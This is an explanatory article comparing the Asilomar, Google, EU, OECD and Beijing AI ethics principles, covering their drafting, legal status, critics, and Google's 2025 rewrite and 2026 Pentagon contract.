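# AI ethics principles compared: the EU, China, the OECD, Google and Asilomar

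## The five documents and what kind of texts they are

AI ethics principles are public statements about how people should build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups have all published them. Most have no legal force, and most use the same few terms, such as fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. Researchers who compare these statements often discuss five published between January 2017 and May 2019: the Asilomar principles, Google's principles, the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and the Beijing principles.

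In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California to find out what researchers and company leaders could agree on. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 Asilomar principles that resulted, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The institute also put the list online as an open letter, *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has 5,720 signatures. In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for its own AI work and four kinds of application that it would not pursue.

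The other three texts appeared within seven weeks of one another in the spring of 2019. The EU guidelines were written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had set up the group the year before. The group presented its text on 8 April. An earlier draft had drawn more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). On 22 May the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which 36 mostly wealthy countries then coordinated policy, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Six non-member countries signed up at the same time.

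The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the 15 Beijing principles three days later. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) describes the academy as a research institute backed by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019) and a journal reprint, *Beijing AI Principles*, give the publication date as 28 May. But the academy's own page, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, gives 25 May, and the state news agency, Xinhua, reported the news on 26 May in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), so the earlier date must be right.

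The table gives the basic facts. Its word counts come from *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compares 21 guidelines.

| Document | Date | Issuing body | Addressee | Number of principles | Approximate length | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute, with conference participants | Mainly AI researchers and developers | 23 | 650 words | None; an open letter |
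| Google's principles | June 2018; new text February 2025 | Google | Google itself | 7 objectives and 4 excluded applications; 3 principles since 2025 | 880 words (2018 text) | None; a company's public commitment |
| EU guidelines | 8 April 2019 | Independent expert group under the European Commission | Organisations and people who develop, deploy or use AI, except consumers | 4 principles and 7 requirements | 16,500 words | None; voluntary guidance |
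| OECD principles | 22 May 2019; revisions in 2023 and 2024 | OECD Council | Governments that sign up, and everyone with an active role in an AI system's life | 5 principles and 5 recommendations to governments | 3,200 words | Not binding; a political commitment |
| Beijing principles | 25 May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Researchers, developers, users and those who govern AI | 15 | 770 words | None; a proposal with institutional endorsements |

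The lengths suggest that these are different kinds of text. An Asilomar principle averages about 28 words, enough only to state an aim. The EU guidelines are about 25 times as long as the whole Asilomar list, because the experts also explained what each of their principles requires and added a closing checklist of questions for developers. (Hagendorff dates the EU text to 2018, so he may have counted the December 2018 draft.) The OECD figure is a little misleading, since the five principles fill only about two pages. Much of the rest is definitions, a preamble and advice to governments.

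### Principles, requirements, red lines and laws

A principle is a general statement of what AI should be or do, and it leaves open how to comply. One of the four principles in the EU guidelines is "explicability", which roughly means that people should be able to understand what an AI system does and why. Two banks could accept this principle in good faith, yet one might publish a technical summary of its lending model while the other gives every rejected applicant a reason.

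A requirement is a more specific condition derived from a principle. For transparency, the EU experts called for records that let others trace how a system reached a result, explanations suited to the person who receives them, and people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. These conditions leave fewer ways to comply, and the bank with the technical summary would have to do more to meet them. The checklist narrows the options further by turning each of the seven requirements into concrete questions about a particular system. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the group, whose work she coordinated, wanted to avoid another list of principles that organisations could sign merely for public relations.

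A red line is a use of AI that a document rules out whatever its benefits. Google's 2018 list of applications it would not pursue comes closest to a set of red lines in the five texts, though not every item on it is absolute. The company excluded weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, without any proviso about benefits. It also excluded technologies likely to cause "overall harm", but added a cost-benefit test: where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The EU experts listed covert AI systems and the tracking of individuals as "critical concerns" for careful consideration, but did not call for a ban. They did write that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should go ahead with the system in that form, although a developer still has to judge when that is the case.

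Unlike these texts, a law obliges particular people or organisations, and a court or public authority can act against those who do not comply. The wording may barely change when a principle becomes law. In June 2019, less than three months after their guidelines came out, the same EU experts advised the Commission and the member states to consider making traceability and outside auditing mandatory for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The guidelines already included this idea in their requirements, but the legal obligation would be new.

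All five documents are soft law, meaning written norms that carry political or reputational weight but that nobody can enforce in court. The OECD's Council adopted its AI principles as a Recommendation, which binds no one, rather than as a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. Governments that formally sign up to a Recommendation, known as adherents, are still expected to do their best to follow it.

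Soft law of this kind can still influence governments without a court to enforce it. The OECD Council instructed one of its committees to report on how adherents were carrying out the principles, after five years and regularly after that, so governments that sign know their conduct will be reviewed. The organisation also runs a public database of national AI policies, which lets outsiders compare what governments have done. A non-binding text is also easy for other bodies to borrow from. In June 2019 the G20, a forum of large economies, expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's, and Smuha points out that this brought in China and Russia, neither of which had taken part in the OECD exercise. The committee's 2024 report concluded that the Recommendation had become a significant and useful reference for national policymaking. This was the OECD's assessment of its own work, though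 the G20's endorsement gives it some outside support.

An organisation that breaks its ethical commitments may lose some reputation or its place in a professional body, but Hagendorff considers these threats too weak to change much. Morley and colleagues call the agreement among published principles "fragile", partly because nothing stops a country or company from adopting a different set when the old one becomes inconvenient. Google has changed its set, and the current text, *Our AI Principles*, has three principles and no list of excluded applications. The OECD has also revised its principles, but it needed a decision of its Council to do so, and the 2024 changes followed a formal review. Soft law evidently varies in strength, and one way to compare texts is by how hard they are to revise.

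Smuha defends non-binding texts on other grounds. She argues that law can lag behind technology or fit a problem badly, and that ethical guidance can fill those gaps and inform later legislation. In her view, a society needs both, and neither can replace the other. Her argument is a persuasive account of what the EU group was trying to do, but it is less helpful for understanding a document whose publisher has no plan for binding rules to follow.

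### Why so many lists appeared at once

The five are among many documents that recommend ethical principles for AI. Morley and colleagues count more than 70 in three years. By then machine learning was being used in decisions such as credit scoring and the sentencing of offenders, and reports of biased or inscrutable systems were increasing, so people who built or bought these systems wanted guidance. Governments from Denmark to Singapore were writing national AI strategies that included ethics. Many of those drafting principles also hoped to shape the debate around their own priorities, which gave them a reason to publish early. Smuha writes of a "race for ethical leadership", which was one argument for giving the EU group only nine months. Some lists responded to a particular embarrassment, as Google's did after months of internal protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which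 the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the project and dozens had resigned. Hagendorff suspects that industry also wants to persuade legislators that companies can govern themselves and that new laws are unnecessary.

These five documents were chosen from more than 70 partly because each seems to represent something larger than itself. Hagendorff left most national and corporate documents out of his comparison. He kept the EU and Beijing texts and a 2016 Obama administration report to represent the three AI "superpowers". He kept the OECD's document because it was supranational and Google's because press coverage had made it well known. The Asilomar list was early, and other writers kept repeating it. Language probably mattered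 as well. TechNode observed that few people outside China knew of the AI ethics statements by the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu, whereas the Beijing principles were available in English.

### Five kinds of author

Using one text to represent each power or sector simplifies the comparison but hides a difficulty. The participants at Asilomar wrote that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and the OECD wrote that they should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The two statements agree, at least in their wording.

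The calls for safety in these documents commit their writers to different things. At Asilomar, individuals said what they thought their field should aim for. Their support did not bind their employers, and nobody has the job of checking what came of it. At the OECD, 42 governments undertook to promote and implement the principle, with a committee to report on progress, but most AI systems belong to companies, which those governments can influence only through policy. Google's principle that AI should "be built and tested for safety" covers only its own work, yet it may be the most direct commitment of the three, because Google also builds the products. Google described its principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions, and it wrote most of them in the form "we will". The other four texts mostly say what somebody "should" do. The EU experts were advising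 other people when they called for safe systems, and the Beijing academy offered its principles "as an initiative" for others to take up.

The Asilomar organisers polled participants on each principle separately, so the 90% figure applies to each one. The 52 EU experts instead adopted their guidelines as a whole by consensus, and according to a note on the first page, not all of them necessarily agree with every statement. Several of the EU experts, and the Commission itself, also sat on the OECD's expert group, and the OECD adopted the EU group's central term, "trustworthy AI". Some of the resemblance between the two texts comes from the same people having worked on both.

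Smuha is clear that the EU guidelines are the work of independent experts, and Hagendorff classes the Beijing principles as a joint product of science, government and industry. The most common mistake is to treat both as government policy. Hagendorff's own table labels them "AI principles of the EU" and "of China". The labels have some basis. The Commission publicly welcomed the guidelines on the day they appeared and encouraged organisations to apply the seven requirements. But the guidelines came from one of the Commission's around 700 expert groups, none of which can make binding rules.

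The name of the Beijing AI Principles can be confusing because journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the Chinese government. The lead drafter, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Xinhua that the principles reflected "our position". The bodies that endorsed them on the day of release included Tsinghua University, Peking University, national research institutes and an industry alliance. China's central government issued a separate text with eight principles on 17 June 2019, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists as *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

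## The Asilomar principles of 2017

The Asilomar conference grounds were well known to scientists before the AI meeting of 2017. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met there to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had voluntarily halted such work the year before. The US National Institutes of Health then turned the meeting's recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, which gave biologists a practical reason to follow them (Blue and Hogan 2024, *Getting democracy wrong*). No public agency turned the AI principles into guidelines for the research it funded.

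### The conference and the 90% rule

The AI conference ran from 6 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 156 people who came to one or both events, among them Google co-founder Larry Page, the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which must be a mistake. Employees of Google, Microsoft and IBM sat on the organising committee alongside academics. The sponsors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute.

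The organisers started on the list well before the conference. According to the Future of Life Institute, they read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, collected the many views on how to manage it, and condensed the overlapping ones into candidate principles. After surveying attendees, who proposed changes and additions, they revised the list substantially. At the conference, small groups reviewed the candidates, wrote some new principles, improved others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers polled all attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

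Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, valued them because they drew on earlier work. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he compared them to a "meta-analysis" of lists from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE.

The institute's account omits the failed versions and the vote on each principle, so it is hard to know what the 90% rule removed. The conference also discouraged people from reporting who had said what. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives some idea of the discussions. The blogger thought most of the candidate principles were "generic platitudes". His own table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, agreed easily, but he heard that people at other tables rolled their eyes or argued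 fiercely.

A 90% threshold probably encourages platitudes. With around 150 people voting, any 16 of them could block a wording. One principle got through by acknowledging the disagreement. It begins "There being no consensus" and says people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, agreed with that as a scientist but told the institute that it bothered him. He read it as a hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also signed, supported the same sentence because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

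Because the rule applied to each principle separately, the 90% figure is weaker evidence of agreement on the whole list than it first appears. If every participant had rejected two of the 23 principles, and these rejections had been spread evenly over the list, each principle would still have had about 91% support, although no participant would have supported the whole document. The actual votes are unlikely to have followed such a neat pattern.

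### Research, ethics and the longer term

The list has five principles on research issues, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The research part is unusual among the five documents because so much of it concerns how researchers and developers treat one another. One principle is about "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among them, and another is that competing teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.

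The blogger at Slate Star Codex explains the worry that two competing teams close to building an extremely capable system will probably both skip the safety tests if whoever finishes first gains a huge advantage. A company cannot solve this problem by behaving well on its own, since it may lose to a less careful rival. Lin liked the goal but doubted that the field could reach it. Doctors and lawyers have required training, licences and professional codes, while anyone who can program can work on AI. He told Gizmodo that the conference had tried to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity".

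The 13 principles on ethics and values are the closest to what other organisations later published. They cover safety, privacy, responsibility, human control, shared benefits and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Two concern transparency. People should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and a system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called these two principles "much too narrow", since many actions of advanced AI will be too subtle for people to notice. Blue and Hogan found a similar gap in the principle on personal data, which covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them.

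"Value alignment" means designing AI so that its goals and behaviour match human values, and the principle of that name applies to "highly autonomous" systems. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher on the organising committee, would have extended it to systems that work closely with a person who makes the final decision. A deeper difficulty is that nobody had settled which values AI should be aligned with, and the principle on research funding in the Future of Life Institute's published list includes this among the questions that still need study.

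The last five principles are about preparing for AI that may become much more capable than people. Their subjects include catastrophic risks and systems that improve themselves. Researchers could find this awkward to discuss in 2017. A speaker at the conference described a postdoc who had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. The Slate Star Codex blogger called the event partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research, and suspected it had convinced everyone that everyone else took the subject seriously, whether or not they did. If he was right, holding the conference may have mattered more than the wording of the principles.

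### Who signed, and what they promised

The open letter's 5,720 signatures seem to date from 2023 or earlier. A California resolution from June 2023, reproduced in LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, the same total. The institute's page still invites signatures, but either nobody has signed since then or the institute has stopped updating the count.

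The best-known signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Musk, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) has biographies of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who now run OpenAI and Anthropic, but that shows only that they were expected at the conference, not that they signed the principles.

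Signing created no duty to report, and most of the principles do not name anyone who has to act. An actor, a cosmologist and the head of an AI laboratory can all sign the statement "AI systems should be safe", but only the head of the laboratory can do much about it. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers said they hoped for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". Lin thought principles were much better than nothing, but he expected "a rough ride" if people relied on them as the main defence.

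### Whether the participants could speak for humanity

Blue and Hogan argue that the institute repeated the main fault of the 1975 meeting: invited experts decided which risks mattered, and everyone else heard about it afterwards. They also think that the AI principles promote longtermism, a movement to protect people in the distant future, and help industry keep control of how society governs AI. In their account, many organisers of the 1975 meeting returned for a workshop 25 years later, where participants concluded that this kind of meeting no longer suited the times, partly because commercial interests in genetics had become so strong. Commercial interests in AI were already strong by the 2017 meeting, and some of the companies had staff on its organising committee.

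The participants were also "mostly Americans and Europeans", according to the Slate Star Codex blogger, who said that they lacked good contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. He asked any such researchers who read his blog to get in touch. *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (Garbowski, 2017) describes the signatories as representatives of high-tech companies and leading scholars of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human abilities through technology.

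Some of this criticism goes too far. Anthony Romero, who headed the American Civil Liberties Union, also signed, and he fits neither of Garbowski's groups. Blue and Hogan write that much of the conference concerned ways to get around regulation, but the published programme includes a session on how to update laws and treaties, with speakers from Romero's organisation and Human Rights Watch. Blue and Hogan's complaint about the invitations is more convincing, because having a few campaigners on a panel is a poor substitute for letting the public help choose the agenda.

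The organisers come closest to an answer when they defend expert meetings in general. The Future of Life Institute believes that gatherings of specialists from industry and academia "can significantly improve common understanding". It also stated a fairly modest aim in 2017, which was to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision at all. It published the list in Chinese, Russian and several other languages and invited the public to discuss it.

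This is a reasonable defence of the meeting but a weaker one of the text. Under the last principle, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all of humanity. Somebody has to identify those ideals, and Lin pointed out that if people share no set of values, they must decide whose ethics to follow, and everyone will recommend their own.

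### California's two resolutions

The California legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Kevin Kiley, a member of the state Assembly, introduced a resolution in April, the Assembly adopted it in June, and the Senate followed on 30 August by 39 votes to none, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The institute announced that the state had adopted "legislation", which may be misleading because a concurrent resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and is not binding. The institute acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles contain no enforceable rules.

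The legislative history in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows that a second resolution, from 2023, failed. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later, and nothing more happened. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) also has no Senate vote. However, AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. That is the day California's two-year legislative session ended, so AGORA probably recorded the resolution's expiry as its adoption.

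The failure doesn't necessarily mean that senators had turned against the principles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) describes the new text as virtually identical to the old one, so the legislature had little to gain by passing it again. No organisation registered support or opposition. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) shows that California adopted a different AI resolution that August, based on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

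### From principles to a call for prohibition

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose a pause. The letter has 31,810 signatures. It quotes the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and the institute argued that developers were failing to meet this standard.

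Neither had happened by that autumn, according to UCLA Blueprint's *Table Talk* (2023). Blue and Hogan note that the biologists of the 1970s had done the reverse, stopping work first and writing their rules afterwards. The letter also revived the disagreement Weld had voiced in 2017, between people most concerned about the harm AI already does and those most concerned about what it might do later.

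The institute went further in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which had 106,385 signatures by April 2026. The 2017 list allowed developers to build superintelligence provided that it served everyone. The signatories of the 2025 statement want a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" as well. Making public consent a condition goes some way towards meeting the objection that experts had left the public out. The institute has also become less patient with voluntary commitments. In February 2026 its co-founder Max Tegmark said that people should not have to depend on a company's own rules for their safety and basic rights, and he urged lawmakers to write red lines into law. (The 2026 text by Berke, Herzog and colleagues, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and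 Biological Security*, comes from a separate conference at the same site.)

Prominent signatories of the 2017 list have since taken different approaches to AI development. Bengio signed both the pause letter and the 2025 statement. Musk also signed the pause letter, but in the same year he founded xAI, which builds the kind of system he had wanted others to stop training. Hassabis has continued to lead Google DeepMind. In May 2023 he joined the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three could claim to be acting on the Asilomar principles, since the list has no rule about when a developer should stop.

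The principle about competition has become harder to follow. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all took part in the 2017 conference and went on to lead four competing AI developers. At the time, Amodei was a research scientist at OpenAI, which Altman had co-founded with Musk.

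## Google's principles, from the 2018 pledge to the 2026 Pentagon contract

Google's principles came out of a dispute over one military contract, Project Maven. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the project's analysis of drone footage as part of the military's targeting work. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop the work, according to Digital Trends. The company then said it would not renew the contract. Chief executSundar Pichai published the principles about a week later, on 7 June 2018, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

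Google's Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. After the protest got Google out of Maven, the Pentagon carried on with the project, and Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the military, took over the contract. The Next Web now puts Palantir's Maven business at $13 billion.

### The text of June 2018

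Pichai set out seven objectives. The first six were that Google's AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. Under the seventh, Google would try to limit harmful uses of its technology. It would consider the technology's main purpose, how easily someone could adapt it to do harm, whether it was unique, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing something to order.

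Google listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The 2018 text allowed surveillance work that respected the norms, and Pichai did not say which norms he meant. Journalists often make the surveillance pledge sound broader than it was. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, for example, describes a promise never to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

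The weapons pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It is unclear whether Maven would have broken the pledge. Software that identifies objects in drone footage injures nobody by itself, but an officer may use the results to choose a target, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that "directly" facilitates injury.

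Pichai said Google would continue its military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, noted that people can repurpose AI, including for military use. In Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), she asks what responsibility developers still have once their products are released. In 2026, Google's staff were arguing with their managers about much the same question.

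### How Google applied the principles

Google has reported on its responsible AI work every year since 2019. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) follows a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. It covers safety filters, privacy controls and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Most of this concerns products, but Google told the BBC that it has a "consistent process" for reviewing government contracts, which includes compliance with its AI principles, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

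Few cases are publicly known in which Google refused work because of its principles. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) credits the principles with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. Turner is well informed but not neutral, since he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and resigned over the 2026 Pentagon agreement.

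The same exclusions were in force in December 2022, when Google won a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations, which they considered a violation of Google's AI rules. The two Pentagon contracts may have differed in ways that justified different decisions, but Google seems to have become more willing to work with the military well before it changed the text of its principles.

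Google had also warned readers that its list of exclusions might change. *AI Principles*, an undated edition of the 2018 principles, ends the list with a sentence saying that "this list may evolve". That sentence is not in Pichai's original post.

### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three principles: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". The table compares the 2018 and 2025 versions of Google's *AI Principles*.

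| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Unfair bias | Seek to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those linked to race, gender, income and similar characteristics | Use design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to avoid unfair bias |
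| Safety | Apply strong safety practices; in appropriate cases, test in constrained environments and monitor after release | Design, test and monitor rigorously; invest in safety research |
| Accountability | A separate objective: feedback, explanations, appeal, and human direction and control | No separate heading; human oversight, due diligence and feedback |
| Privacy | Notice and consent, privacy safeguards, control over data | Promote privacy and security |
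| Weapons | Excluded if the principal purpose is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Technologies excluded if their purpose contravenes these principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" these principles |

In 2025 Google removed the whole list of excluded applications from its principles but kept the cost-benefit test. In the 2018 version, that test appeared in the first objective and in the exclusion for overall harm, but not in the other three exclusions. The revised principles allow Google to weigh the benefits of a weapon against its risks, as it would for any other product.

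Google also removed the heading on accountability and some of the content under it. In 2018 it said that it would design systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". The principles still include feedback, but Google has dropped the commitment to explanations and appeal.

The clause on international law and human rights survives in a weaker form. Google used to rule out any technology whose purpose contravened these principles. It now promises "appropriate" oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with user goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights. These aims can conflict, especially when the user is an army, and Google does not say which should come first. Google's *Responsible AI*, which announced the change, is somewhat firmer, promising work that will "stay consistent with" international law and human rights.

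Google kept its 2018 commitments on unfair bias, testing and privacy, mostly in fewer words, and added one on respecting intellectual property.

### Google's reasons and the critics' reading

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote the announcement. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published common frameworks. They also described a global competition for AI leadership. They wanted democracies to lead and companies to help create AI that "supports national security".

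The growth of AI and the new frameworks might explain why Google wanted shorter and more general principles. Only the argument about competition gives much reason to drop a weapons pledge, but Hassabis and Manyika did not connect the two, and their post does not mention weapons or surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when AFP asked about the missing pledges, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to a blog post that did not mention them either.

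Critics focused on what Google had removed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, accused the company of replacing its commitments with vague language and noted that President Trump had just overturned President Biden's executive order on AI safety. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) is a little unfair on one point, because the "imprecise commitments" it quotes come from the announcement, not the new principles.

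In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called Google's new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The center accepted that some readers would find the change to the human rights clause cosmetic and that Google understandably wanted to stay competitive, but it asked the company to justify the change and explain in detail which safeguards would replace the old commitment.

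Hassabis and Manyika said Google would assess whether the benefits of future work substantially outweighed the risks, and would consider whether the work needed "bespoke research and development" or only widely available, general-purpose technology. This distinction resembles the factor in the 2018 text about Google's own part in a project. It was dropped from the principles but kept in the announcement, and it fits Google's decisions about military work a year later.

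### The staff letter of April 2026

Google's work for the Pentagon grew quickly after the rewrite. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service built on Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the department's three million personnel to use on unclassified systems. The Pentagon also wanted AI for classified work. According to Turner, a memo of 9 January gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use".

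Anthropic, a rival AI developer, refused to give up contractual limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. More than 900 Google employees publicly urged Google to support Anthropic's limits, according to The Decoder. Turner also organised an internal petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and about 250 people signed it. Dean and other Google staff then signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic.

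On 27 April hundreds of employees wrote to Pichai about Google's own negotiations. They asked him to refuse all classified work, because the company would have no way of knowing what the military did with its AI on classified systems. They cited lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but wrote that their concern "extends beyond" these, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

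Reports differ on how many people signed the letter. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) takes its figure of more than 600 from a statement about the letter, which also put the number of directors, senior directors and vice presidents at more than 20. One Next Web article gives more than 580, citing Bloomberg, and another, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, gives more than 560. These are probably counts of the same growing list at different times. The only source for the figure of around a thousand signatures by early May is an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. The earlier figure of more than 900 is for the appeal in support of Anthropic.

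### What the Pentagon agreement allows

Within a day of the letter, the technology publication The Information reported that Google had signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". Google's public sector division described the contract as an extension of an agreement from the previous November. On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar arrangements with eight companies, including Google.

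Neither side had released the contract by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the companies for copies. In her letter, Warren (2026) also asked whether their staff could see the military's queries and whether they could stop a use that crossed one of their red lines. The public knows the terms mainly from The Information's reporting, which other outlets have quoted.

According to those reports, one clause of the contract covers two uses of Google's AI: "domestic mass surveillance" and autonomous weapons, including software that picks targets. Under the clause, the AI is not meant for either use and "should not" serve them unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not" has no legal weight here. In his reading, ignoring the clause would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract.

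The rest of the clause is also loosely worded. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, noted that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person decides anything between the identification of a target and the order to fire. As quoted, the clause could also be read to permit domestic mass surveillance if someone oversees it. The word "domestic" leaves out people in other countries, whom Google's 2018 pledge had covered, at least against surveillance that violated international norms.

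The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions by the government. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and content filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan that if a safeguard in the model blocks something lawful the government wants to do, Google has to remove the safeguard.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon appears stricter. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), and Bullock thought it had also obtained some kind of guarantee against certain forms of domestic surveillance. But he cautioned that only part of the contract was public and that other clauses might undermine these protections.

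### The drone contest and Google's defence

Two months earlier, Google had withdrawn from another military project, a $100 million Pentagon prize competition for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google had advanced in the competition before it notified the government of its withdrawal on 11 February. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had seen records showing the decision followed an internal ethics review.

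Google's two decisions are consistent with the distinction Hassabis and Manyika drew in 2025. The drone contest called for a tool made to control weapons, while the Pentagon agreement provides access to general-purpose models through an API, which lets a customer's software use them. The distinction is coherent, and it puts some limit on what Google's engineers will be asked to build. But it does little to limit how the military uses Gemini, since an officer can use a general-purpose model to help plan an attack.

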